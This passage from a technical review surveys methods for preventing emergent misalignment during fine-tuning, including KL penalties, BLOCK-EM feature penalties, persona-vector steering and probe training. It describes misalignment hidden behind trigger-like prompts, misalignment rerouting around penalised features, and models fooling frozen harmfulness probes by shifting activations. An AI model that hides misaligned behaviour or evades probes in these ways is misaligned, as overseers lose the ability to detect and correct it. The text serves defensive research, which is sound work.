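where $H(p)$, the entropy of the original prediction, doesn't depend on the fine-tuned model. Training on these answers therefore amounts to a KL penalty on neutral text, estimated from samples, and the amount of added data plays the part of $\lambda$.

Interleaving 20% on-policy data reduced general misalignment in the 32B model to 0.18% on the legal dataset and 2.25% on the medical one, with under half a percent of answers incoherent on either. In-domain misalignment was 25.25% and 61.96%, respectively. These results suggest that the KL penalty in this comparison had drawbacks because it was applied to the training examples, and they are not evidence against drift penalties in general.

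The true penalty should get more out of a small collection of texts than sampled answers do, because it compares the whole prediction at every token, whereas a sampled answer supplies only the token that happened to come up. That may be why Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about added data. They compared seven methods of preventing emergent misalignment and similar failures when alignment data is limited. Mixing that data into training was not enough, but a simple KL penalty on the same kind of data outperformed more sophisticated methods. They still found a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment.

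The content of the added data also matters. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model became broadly misaligned even though half of its medical training data was correct. Their own added data comes from many domains, much like the general questions in the test. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) got better results from adding a model's answers to questions about itself than from adding benign instructions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, a dataset that also causes emergent misalignment, and tried benign data in amounts from 1% to 33% of the mix. The self-descriptions also outperformed inoculation prompting when averaged over four tests. The two defences helped on largely different tests, so a single misalignment rate can hide what a defence misses. These results come from one model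 and one dataset. At 33% of the mix, the added data also makes training 50% longer.

### How much the questions affect the rates

All the rates of general misalignment above depend on a short list of questions, most of them a sentence or two long. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) used the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 to investigate why studies disagree about interleaving. No single property of the added data explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the test questions, since lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment in both models.

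The 0.79% for Interleaving++ is a rate for these questions at this length, and it may not hold for the long documents or conversations that people often give a deployed model. The comparison between defences is more reliable than the individual rates because every model answered the same questions. But a defence could work better on short prompts than on long ones, so longer prompts might change the ranking. Repeating the comparison at several prompt lengths would show whether they do, and wouldn't require any new training.

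Prompt changes much smaller than added length can also affect measured misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) appended one or a few random tokens to eight standard questions, in 200 different ways. They sampled 30 answers to each variant from models fine-tuned on harmful data and had a judge score them from 0 (benign) to 100 (evil). Across these variants, the average score for a question varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model, although the added tokens left the question's meaning largely unchanged.

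Some of the variation between questions is predictable. Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model gives more evil answers to prompts whose activations in the original model are closer to those of the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content also reduced misalignment by about half on average. Distance may be one reason the code dataset produced so much less general misalignment than the other three in the 7B model. But it doesn't explain the effect of random tokens, for which distance was a poor predictor.

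*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that whether a set of benign examples prevents emergent misalignment depends on whether it falls within a particular region of the model's activation space. Rewriting the examples to fall in that region made them much more effective. This could offer another way to choose data for interleaving.

The more serious problem is that a defence can keep misalignment out of answers to the usual questions without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual questions were misaligned. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that resembled the training data, telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as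 a Python string. The rate rose to 25.0% for the 90% mix, and was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mix was insecure code. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with rates of 43.3% and 31.2%.

The interleaved runs of Kaczér and colleagues contained an even larger share of harmful data, about 95% when 5% other data was added, so their low general rates could hide the same thing. The high in-domain rates show that the harmful behaviour is still there, but not how far from the training domain a prompt can be and still trigger it. An example from Dubiński and colleagues suggests that it can be quite far. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

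Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues could bring the misalignment back with the original inoculation prompt, with harmless prompts of a similar form, and even with prompts that meant the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts closest to the inoculation prompt in the model's activations bring it back most strongly, and that this closeness predicts the effect better than similarity of wording does.

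These experiments cover added data and inoculation prompting, not KL penalties. A penalty on the training examples might do better, because it acts on the prompts that would serve as triggers. However, it does so by making the model learn less of the harmful task, and any remaining misalignment would most likely appear on prompts that resemble the training data. A trainer who relies on a KL penalty should therefore test it with such prompts too.

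## Penalising the features that carry misaligned behaviour

A KL penalty on harmful training examples opposes everything the model learns from them, including the narrow task. A more selective penalty would oppose only the internal changes that make the model misaligned outside that task. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) identifies 20 SAE features that influence how often a model gives misaligned answers, then penalises changes in those features while an adapter trains on the harmful data. Over one epoch, the penalty prevented most of the emergent misalignment with little loss of task performance, but the misalignment came back when training continued.

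### Choosing 20 features out of 131,000

Ustaomeroglu and Qu worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and rank-16 LoRA adapters. Their main dataset has 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They read the features from the output of layer 20 (of 32), using an existing SAE with about 131,000 features.

They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on the financial data without a penalty, which gave them a misaligned model for comparison. They then chose the features in three stages, using 44 prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour such as deception:

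1. Run the original and the misaligned model on the prompts, and average each feature's score over all tokens. Keep the 250 features that rose most after fine-tuning and the 250 that fell most.
2. Test each of these by steering. Shift the original model's activations along the feature's direction, the way fine-tuning moved it, and record how much more often the model gives misaligned answers. Shift the misaligned model the opposite way and record how much less often it does. Add the two effects, and keep the 40 best rising features and the 40 best falling ones.
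3. Steer with each remaining feature at a range of strengths, and find the greatest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Rank the features by their effects at that strength, and keep the best 20.

The second stage exists because a feature can change during fine-tuning without causing misalignment. For example, training on financial advice presumably strengthens features for money. The third stage has a quality limit because strong steering can break a model's answers. Without the limit, steering a feature could seem to repair misalignment when it only made the model produce gibberish.

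For the 20 features in their main experiments, the researchers used a slight variant of the third stage. They kept only features that could both cause and reduce misalignment, then ranked them solely by how much they reduced it. They found no meaningful difference in performance between this variant and the original.

This selection takes a lot of computation. The second stage needs at least 44,000 answers, one per prompt from each steered model, and a 72B judge model has to grade them all. Ustaomeroglu and Qu published their feature lists so that others can skip this work, but each list is only useful with the model and SAE it came from.

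### A one-sided loss

The penalty treats the features that rose in the misaligned model ($K^+$) differently from those that fell ($K^-$). For a training example $x$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+}\max(0,\, z_{t,k} - z^0_{t,k})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-}\max(0,\, z^0_{t,k} - z_{t,k})^2\right]$$

Here $z_{t,k}$ is the score of feature $k$ at token $t$ in the model being trained, and $z^0_{t,k}$ is its score in the original model on the same text. $T$ contains only the tokens that count towards the task loss, normally those of the training completions. The penalty therefore measures drift on the bad advice and uses no neutral text.

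Suppose there is one feature from each group, A and B, and the original model scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.8 at some token in an answer about pensions.

| Feature | Original score | New score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in $K^+$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| A, in $K^+$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B, in $K^-$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| B, in $K^-$ | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |

If A rises to 0.9 and B falls to 0.5, the token contributes 0.25. If A falls to 0.2 and B rises to 1.2, the token contributes nothing, although the total movement is the same. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, a completion made up of tokens like the first one would add 250 to a task loss of perhaps one or two, so the adapter has to keep these features almost exactly where they were or move them in the permitted direction.

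A one-sided penalty also never pushes a feature beyond its original value, which may be an advantage over steering. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites an experiment on a 7B model that steered activations away from a harmful persona during training. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, apparently because training compensated for the steering.

### Results after one epoch

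Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the trained models on 29 general prompts that they hadn't used to choose the features. Two judge models graded the severity of misalignment from 1 to 5, and an answer graded 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The task was to give incorrect financial advice, so in-domain performance was the share of held-out financial questions on which the model did so.

Without a penalty, 40% of the general answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. At $\lambda = 10^3$ the rate fell to 21%, with negligible incoherence and about as much bad financial advice as without the penalty. At $\lambda = 10^5$ it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent, counting off-topic and absurd ones. These figures are averages over three training runs. Small differences are weak evidence with so few prompts. If each model answered each prompt once, 2.8% is two or three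 answers out of 87.

A moderate penalty gave a better compromise. The researchers penalised the same 20 features they had found with the financial data while training on six domains, including bad health, legal and career advice. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and in-domain performance fell by 4.14% relative to training without a penalty. The KL penalty of Kaczér and colleagues removed a similar share of general misalignment from a different model, but it also removed nearly half of the in-domain misalignment.

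The abstract of *BLOCK-EM* makes the stronger claim of a reduction of up to 95% with "no degradation" in quality or task performance. The 20 features caused a little degradation. The abstract's claim seems to rest on a set of 42 features that the researchers collected from several differently trained models. This set did best of those they compared across the six domains.

The results reported for that set are inconsistent. At $\lambda = 10^4$, a figure caption gives a 95.1% reduction in misalignment, slightly less incoherence than without a penalty, and a 24.65% improvement in task performance. The text gives a 97% reduction, slightly more incoherence and a 40.37% improvement. Both improvement figures are also hard to interpret because they average relative changes over the domains. A rise from 10% to 25% in one domain would be a 150% relative increase, which alone would add 25 points to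 a six-domain average. The 93% result, with its small drawbacks, is safer to rely on.

### Controls and the choice of layers

Several controls tested whether these particular features matter. Penalising 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment at all, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because only a few of an SAE's features are active on any token. Most randomly chosen features would probably stay inactive on financial text with or without the penalty.

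The better control used the 20 features with the largest shifts after fine-tuning and skipped the steering tests. These features move during training, so penalising them restricts the model. This penalty reduced misalignment, but much less than penalising the features that had passed the steering tests. The direction assigned to each feature also mattered. Randomly reassigning the same 20 features between $K^+$ and $K^-$ made the penalty much less effective, and penalising only one of the two groups also weakened it.

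Misalignment also fell as the researchers penalised more features, with a sharp drop at about 13. Penalising only the three features added between 10 and 13 had little effect. The drop seems to come from penalising enough features at once, as one would expect if several of them can produce the same behaviour.

The features also seem to carry misaligned behaviour in general, not just bad financial advice. Penalising the features found with financial data worked in the other domains, and penalising those found with health data worked on the financial task. BLOCK-EM also reduced misalignment in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, but in these models in-domain performance fell moderately.

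The penalty's gradient reaches only the adapters up to layer 20, so those in layers 21 to 32 can bypass it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze these later layers, the trade-off improved. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its unpenalised level even at $\lambda = 50{,}000$. The model learned the financial task about as well as before.

Penalising newly chosen features at layer 32, the final layer, worked much less well, although having no layers after it might have been expected to prevent a bypass. Part of the reason may be that the SAE for that layer came from the base version of the model, before instruction tuning.

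### The comparison with a KL penalty

The researchers mainly compared BLOCK-EM with a KL penalty, taking the fine-tuned model's prediction as $p$ and the original's as $q$. They added the penalty to the task loss, evidently on the same training examples, as Kaczér and colleagues did. They tried eight strengths from 0.01 to 1 in all six domains. For the same loss of in-domain performance, BLOCK-EM prevented more misalignment than the penalty did.

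This is unsurprising, since the 20 features leave predictions free to change and restrict at most 20 of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 20.

The comparison therefore favours feature scores over predictions as a read-out on the training data, but doesn't settle which defence is best. To justify the work of choosing its features, BLOCK-EM would also have to beat, on the same model and data, both Soligo and colleagues' KL penalty on other domains and the data mixing that Kaczér and colleagues tested.

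### Misalignment returns with further training

BLOCK-EM's main failure was that misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one epoch, even with a strong penalty. At $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of the general answers were misaligned after two epochs. These runs used a constant learning rate, set at half the usual starting value, so their first epoch isn't directly comparable with the earlier results.

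The penalty stayed near zero throughout because the 20 features had not moved in the forbidden direction, so a trainer who watched only the penalty would have seen nothing wrong. A trainer who relied only on frozen probes could miss the problem in the same way.

Longer training may encourage misalignment even without any rerouting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that emergent misalignment appears late, after the model has nearly finished learning its task. Stopping early eliminated the misalignment and kept 93% of task performance on average. Early stopping is therefore an easy alternative to BLOCK-EM, and a sensible precaution when using BLOCK-EM. It may not suit every dataset, however. With medical training data, it avoided a spread of untruthfulness in only 67% of cases.

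Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the return, which could all be partly true:

1. The SAE has become out of date. Fine-tuning may change what the features mean, so holding their scores still no longer prevents the behaviour.
2. The 20 features are incomplete. Layers 1 to 20 may learn to represent misalignment along other directions at layer 20.
3. The later layers bypass the penalty. Layers 21 to 32 may learn to produce misaligned answers from activations that look harmless at layer 20.

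To check whether the SAE had become out of date, the researchers measured how accurately it reconstructed the layer-20 activations as training went on, and it remained accurate. They also cite earlier work in which SAEs usually transferred between base and chat models. The reconstruction test is only a sanity check, as they call it, because an SAE can reconstruct an activation well even if a feature no longer has the same effect on the model's answers. Using the original 20 features to steer the model in which misalignment re-emerged would test those effects more directly, but the researchers reused the steering scores from the first misaligned model.

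Freezing layers 21 to 32 had worked well over one epoch, so the researchers repeated the longer training with those layers frozen to test whether they were bypassing the penalty. Misalignment still came back, so changes in the later layers are not necessary for its return, though they might still contribute when those layers are trained.

Activation patching gave more evidence about where the misalignment arises. The researchers ran the original model and the model that had become misaligned again at $\lambda = 3{,}000$ on the same text, and copied selected activations from the original into the misaligned one.

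In the first experiment, the researchers patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time, and let the model answer normally. Patching a layer before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or a later layer. The researchers treat this as weak evidence because an early patch affects how all the following layers process the prompt, while a late patch affects only a few. Early layers therefore had an advantage in this test, whatever the cause of the misalignment.

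The second experiment is much more convincing. As the fine-tuned model wrote each answer, the researchers replaced the newest token's activation at layer 20 with the original model's at every step. None of the answers were misaligned or incoherent, and 2% were refusals. Layers 21 to 32 still had their fine-tuned weights, so those weights can't produce the misalignment without a signal already present in the fine-tuned model's activation at layer 20.

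This result is evidence against the third explanation, but it doesn't distinguish between the first two. Patching replaces the whole activation, so it would remove misalignment whether it was carried by original features whose meanings had changed or by new ones.

To test whether other features were causing the misalignment, the researchers ran their selection procedure again, comparing the original model with the re-emerged one. They found a new set of 20 features at layer 20 that could steer misalignment. The combined score from the selection stages adds the misalignment a feature can cause to the misalignment it can repair. The new features averaged 14% on this score, compared with 24% for the original ones. The penalty therefore didn't cover all the features at layer 20 that could steer misalignment.

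Ustaomeroglu and Qu favour the second explanation because it fits all these results. The penalised features stayed still, the misalignment was present by layer 20, and a new search found other features there that could produce it. Their case is good, but it relies on the weak reconstruction test to set aside the first explanation.

### Why incomplete coverage only delays the problem

A toy calculation shows how this could produce a gradual return. Suppose a general harmful tendency helps the model fit the training data, and the model can express it along two directions. Movement $u_1$ along the first is penalised. Movement $u_2$ along the second is free but helps only $\varepsilon$ times as much per unit. The task loss is

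$$(1 - u_1 - \varepsilon u_2)^2$$

With small gradient steps, the remaining gap $1 - u_1 - \varepsilon u_2$ shrinks at a rate proportional to $1 + \varepsilon^2$ if both directions are free, and to $\varepsilon^2$ if a strong penalty holds $u_1$ at zero. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the penalised model learns the tendency five times more slowly. When an unpenalised model has closed 90% of the gap, the penalised one has closed only 37%, so the defence looks fairly successful. With five times as many steps, the penalised model also reaches 90%. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the penalty already holds $u_1$ at zero.

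The calculation assumes that training continues to favour learning the general tendency, as Soligo and colleagues found in their medical experiments. They checked for a hidden tendency by scaling up the trained parameters, and that check would be worth repeating on a BLOCK-EM model after one epoch.

The researchers also tried penalising the new features. They built a set of 100 from the financial features and those they had found in the re-emerged model, then repeated the longer training. Misalignment was lower than with the original 20 at every epoch and penalty strength shown, but they say this only partially restored the defence.

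It isn't clear how much of that improvement came from the source of the new features, because the larger set also had five times as many features. When the researchers compared 15 sets over one epoch, the size of a set mattered much more than the source of its features. A set of 100 features from the financial model alone would have been the right control.

Penalising larger sets of features tended to reduce in-domain performance, and a strong penalty on a large set could destabilise training. If a trainer keeps adding features to block every route to misaligned behaviour, the penalty gradually approaches one on the whole activation, which reduces task performance more.

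### Removing directions during training

Nadaf tried a stricter constraint on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, removing a few directions completely instead of penalising movement along them. These directions can be found without a misaligned model. The original model processes the same response twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes a careful speaker. The differences between the two sets of activations, over many responses, define a subspace of at most four dimensions at each of three layers.

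If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, every forward pass during fine-tuning replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h - QQ^\top h$$

The later layers never receive anything along those directions, and no gradient passes back along them. Nadaf removed the constraint before testing the model. Training with the constraint reduced misalignment on general questions from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. But a random subspace carries much less of the activation, so this control doesn't show whether removing other heavily used directions would have had the same effect.

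Misalignment didn't return in a second epoch under the constraint, but the share of in-domain answers that followed the harmful training also fell, from 90.2% to zero. The result therefore doesn't show that the constraint is stronger than BLOCK-EM. BLOCK-EM's misalignment returned in models that were learning to give bad financial advice, whereas this model had apparently learned nothing that could generalise. Nadaf also points out that the misalignment rate and the in-domain rate come from the same alignment score, so anything that made the model's answers better aligned everywhere would lower both.

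When Nadaf instead removed the subspace from an already misaligned model as it generated its answers, misalignment fell by only 36%. By then the behaviour may no longer have depended on that subspace alone, as the BLOCK-EM experiments suggest, or removing the subspace at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

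## Penalising the score of a named concept

Choosing BLOCK-EM's features took a lot of computation because each one had to pass a steering test. Starting from a named concept, such as evil, dishonesty or the Chinese language, takes less. The trainer finds a direction or feature that tracks the concept and restrains the activations' score on it during fine-tuning. The trainer has to guess in advance which concept will matter, and the method works only if the score still tracks the concept after training has changed the activations.

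### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait. The vector is the average activation on responses that show the trait minus the average on responses that don't, and the score is an activation's projection onto it:

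$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}, \qquad s(h) = \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If fine-tuning moves an activation by $\delta$, the score changes by $v \cdot \delta / \lVert v \rVert$. A projection penalty is $\lambda$ times the square of that change.

The score is also useful without a penalty. Developers can compute it after the model has read a prompt and before it answers, for early warning that the model is shifting towards the trait. They can also compare training examples with the original model's activations along $v$ and remove the examples most likely to cause a shift.

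Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared the score with behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B after fine-tuning on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. They built the persona direction from misaligned and aligned responses. After low-rank LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The average activation drift had a cosine of +0.17 with the persona direction for rank-1 LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, so the direction of movement matched the behaviour.

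A cosine of 0.17 also means that only about 3% of the squared length of the average drift lay along the persona direction. A projection penalty would have left the other 97% unpenalised, so it should interfere little with learning the target task. But the penalty is useful only if the small part it restrains causes the harm.

The direction does seem to cause some of the misalignment. In a model trained on openly harmful data, removing the direction from the activations reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%. The remaining half evidently didn't depend on this direction, so holding the score constant might still leave much of the misalignment.

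Some evidence suggests that a direction taken from the original model stays meaningful. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from early checkpoints of Apertus-8B and found that they could still steer the finished instruction-tuned model. But that training did not penalise scores along the vectors, and the probe experiments described below show how much difference a penalty makes.

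### Supplying the shift during training

The persona-vector steering that Kaczér and colleagues tested is preventative steering, a method from Chen and colleagues. The trainer supplies the unwanted shift during fine-tuning instead of penalising it.

The toy model from the previous section shows why adding the unwanted trait can help. Let $u_1$ be learned movement along the persona direction, $u_2$ movement along another direction that helps $\varepsilon$ times as much, and $c$ the shift that the trainer supplies. The task loss is

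$$(1 - c - u_1 - \varepsilon u_2)^2$$

With $c = 1$ the loss is already zero, so training leaves $u_1$ and $u_2$ unchanged, and the model is the same as before once the trainer removes the shift. Preventative steering therefore removes the pressure to lower the loss in some other way, whereas a penalty only blocks one way of lowering it.

This depends on setting $c$ about right. If $c$ is too small, some incentive remains, and if it is too large, the model learns to shift in the opposite direction. Steering also means that the model never runs during training in the state in which people will use it.

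In the toy model, the defence backfires when $c$ is negative. At $c = -1$, the model has to learn a combined movement of 2 to fit the data, and all of that movement remains when the steering stops. This may have happened in the experiment Nadaf cited, which appears to be Drake and Eberstadt's. They steered a model away from the persona while it trained on bad medical advice, and misalignment roughly doubled. Steering along matched random directions caused no such rise, and the result held across three training seeds.

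Drake and Eberstadt think working against the persona is counterproductive because it is only one part of how a model learns openly harmful advice. They think removing the direction works better for insecure code, where the persona is a shortcut. A simpler explanation for the medical result is that the model learns to compensate for the subtracted vector. That would also make the result weak evidence against removing a direction outright, because a model can learn to add back a vector that the trainer subtracts but can't restore a component that the trainer deletes on every pass.

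### Stopping unexpected changes of language

A penalty should work more easily when the training data doesn't require the concept. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studied one such case, unexpected code-switching, in which a multilingual model inserts, for example, Chinese into an answer in Arabic or Thai. This usually affected less than 1% of the answers in the study, but it confuses readers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on sparse autoencoders for the Qwen models, notes that ordinary fine-tuning has no explicit signal against code-switching because it only teaches the model to match the target answer.

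Deng and colleagues looked for SAE features that are much more active in one language than in others. They ranked features for Chinese by their average activation on Chinese text minus their average activation on other languages. They found that the Chinese feature's score rises over the tokens just before a model switches to Chinese. Subtracting this feature's direction from the activation just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting the English feature's direction had little effect.

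Their method, SASFT, adds a one-sided penalty during fine-tuning. If $C$ is the unwanted language, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}_{j \neq C}\, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_j} \sum_{k \in S_C} \max(0,\, f_k(h) - \alpha_{j,k})$$

Here $D_j$ contains the activations on training text in language $j$, and $S_C$ is the set of features specific to $C$. The score $f_k$ is the value of feature $k$ before the SAE sets negative values to zero, and $\alpha_{j,k}$ is its average in language $j$, estimated beforehand. The penalty excludes text in $C$, where the features should be active.

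Using an average as the threshold matters because the average is often negative. Suppose the Chinese feature averages −3 on Arabic text. A score of −1 then adds 2 to the penalty, even though the feature would be inactive in the SAE's output. With a threshold of zero, the score could rise by 3 before the penalty had any effect. In Gemma-2-2B, a threshold of zero raised switching to Russian from 0.57% to 0.90% in one setting, while the average threshold lowered it to 0.22%.

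SASFT differs slightly from a drift penalty as defined so far, because it doesn't compare each activation with the original model's activation on the same text. It uses a single average for a whole language, so a score that starts below that average can rise to it without penalty.

The researchers fine-tuned five base models on 110,000 or 210,000 examples, apparently training all the weights. They penalised two features in each of the last two layers. As one alternative, they penalised the probability of tokens in the unwanted language. The table gives the percentage of answers containing unexpected Chinese after training on the smaller dataset. The last column is the average change on seven multilingual benchmarks relative to ordinary fine-tuning, calculated here from the published scores.

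| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Token penalty | SASFT | Benchmark change with SASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.32 | +0.1 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.34 | +0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.32 | +0.7 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.31 | −0.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −0.2 points |

These small rates are fairly reliable because each comes from 27,568 answers. For Gemma-2-2B, the number of faulty answers fell from about 187 (0.68%) to about 88 (0.32%).

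Across Chinese, Russian and Korean, SASFT reduced switching by more than half in 23 of 30 cases. The smallest reduction was 19%, and in one case SASFT eliminated switching to Korean. SASFT did better than the token penalty in all 30 cases, which is good evidence for penalising an internal score if the researchers tuned both methods equally well. Reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in the right language beat SASFT in only two cases and sometimes made switching worse.

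The average changes in benchmark scores were close to zero. The largest fall was 2.9 points, for Qwen3-8B on a test of common sense, and the largest rise was 4.1 points, for Llama on programming. There were about as many gains as losses, so the penalty doesn't seem to have interfered with general ability.

SASFT probably avoids BLOCK-EM's main problem because a good Arabic answer doesn't need Chinese. Finding another way to represent Chinese wouldn't reduce the task loss, so training doesn't push the model to reroute around the penalised features. When a model trains on harmful advice, the unwanted behaviour does reduce the loss, so a low score is much less reassuring.

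### Removing a concept instead of penalising it

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) removed concepts during training on insecure code. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), deletes chosen directions from the activations during training only, as Nadaf's later experiments did. The directions come from SAE features or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most.

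Drake and Eberstadt report that CAFT with PCA directions reduced misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* says that CAFT achieved a better trade-off than the alternatives on these two models, but objects that it requires an SAE for each model and a person to interpret the features. Using PCA avoids the SAE, but someone still has to decide which directions represent the unwanted concept.

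A drift penalty lets the model keep using the concept as much as it did before, whereas CAFT makes the model learn its task without the concept. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* that the original model may need the concept for the task. For instance, a coding model might use a representation of malicious intent to recognise a security hole.

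Their own method, GRASP, tries to prevent only new reliance on the concept, and doesn't require anyone to name it:

1. Fine-tune with LoRA as usual, then discard the adapter but keep its weight update $\Delta W$ for analysis.
2. For each adapted matrix, find the strongest pair of input and output directions in $\Delta W$, which are its top singular vectors $v$ and $u$.
3. Fine-tune again from the original model, removing the part of each gradient that would change $u^\top W v$.

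The quantity $u^\top W v$ measures how strongly the matrix turns input along $v$ into output along $u$. GRASP is meant to hold this quantity at its original value, so that whatever the original model does with those directions stays intact. This is close to a drift penalty with an infinite $\lambda$ on one number per matrix. With LoRA, the constraint holds only approximately, because the trainable matrices are $A$ and $B$, and updates to them can change $u^\top W v$ even after the projection.

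In a 32B coding model fine-tuned on insecure code, GRASP removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance. In a 1.5B model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. The strongest alternative matched that reduction, but its task performance collapsed. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, and GRASP more than halved the resulting political drift on unrelated topics.

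GRASP relies on the unwanted trait being the strongest pattern in the update. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this is likely when every example shares the trait but the task is varied. If the task were simple and repetitive, its pattern might be the strongest, and GRASP would block the learning that the trainer wanted. GRASP also doubles the amount of fine-tuning.

### Why a frozen probe stops working

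Training against a fixed score can lower the score without changing the behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) demonstrates this with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. The experiments used rank-64 LoRA adapters on two models that complied with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals had been disabled by deleting a direction from its weights.

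The setup reverses the usual roles. Lowering the concept score is the task, and a separate KL penalty limits drift. At each step the model writes answers to harmful and benign requests, and the probe scores every token's activation at layer 19. The probe loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max(0,\, 1 + w \cdot h_t + b)$$

where $T$ contains the tokens of the answers. A positive score $w \cdot h_t + b$ indicates harmfulness, and the loss reaches zero once every score is −1 or lower.

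When the probe was frozen, the loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. The activations had moved together across the probe's boundary. If every activation shifts by $-a\,w/\lVert w \rVert$, the score falls by $a\lVert w \rVert$ for both harmful and benign text. The probe then classifies everything as benign, but the difference between the two kinds of text remains, so later layers can still use it.

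This shift lowers the benign scores well below their original values. The probe loss is one-sided, so it doesn't penalise that fall, but a two-sided drift penalty on benign text would. Even with that penalty, the adapter could learn to move only the harmful activations, or to represent harmfulness along a direction the probe doesn't measure.

### Refitting the probe

The remedy in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* is to keep updating the probe. After each change to the model, the procedure is as follows:

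1. Run labelled harmful and benign answers through the changed model to get new activations. The labelled set has 750 answers of each kind.
2. Continue training the probe on those activations, for 2,000 steps in the case of a single linear probe.
3. Hold the new probe fixed while the model takes its next step.

A uniform shift no longer helps, because the boundary moves with the activations. By the end of training, the linear probes had rotated by up to about 90° from their original directions. Starting each probe from scratch worked about as well as updating the old one, which suggests that fitting the current activations is what matters.

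The KL penalty compares the model's predictions with the original model's on benign instructions and answers. Each step uses 16 examples from a pool of 1,000, with a weight of 4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral. Because the penalty covers different text from the harmful answers, it can discourage general damage without directly preserving the harmful behaviour. It can't detect the frozen-probe problem, though, since a shift that doesn't affect later layers leaves the predictions unchanged. All the reported probe runs used this penalty, so its contribution to retention is unknown.

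The table gives results for Llama. Harm scores run from 0 to 1 and come from 40 held-out harmful requests. In the prefill test, an attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and the model continues. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions.

| Training | Harm, direct request | Harm, prefill | MMLU | School maths | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before probe training | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
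| Frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Linear probe refitted from scratch | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 16 updated nonlinear probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The difference was larger for Mistral. Its direct-request score fell from 0.73 to 0.61 with a frozen linear probe and to 0.06 with an updated one.

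The researchers reported only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original average ability score, which may make the results look better. Even so, Llama's instruction-following score fell by 6 to 9 points in every version in the table. The test has only 100 prompts, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

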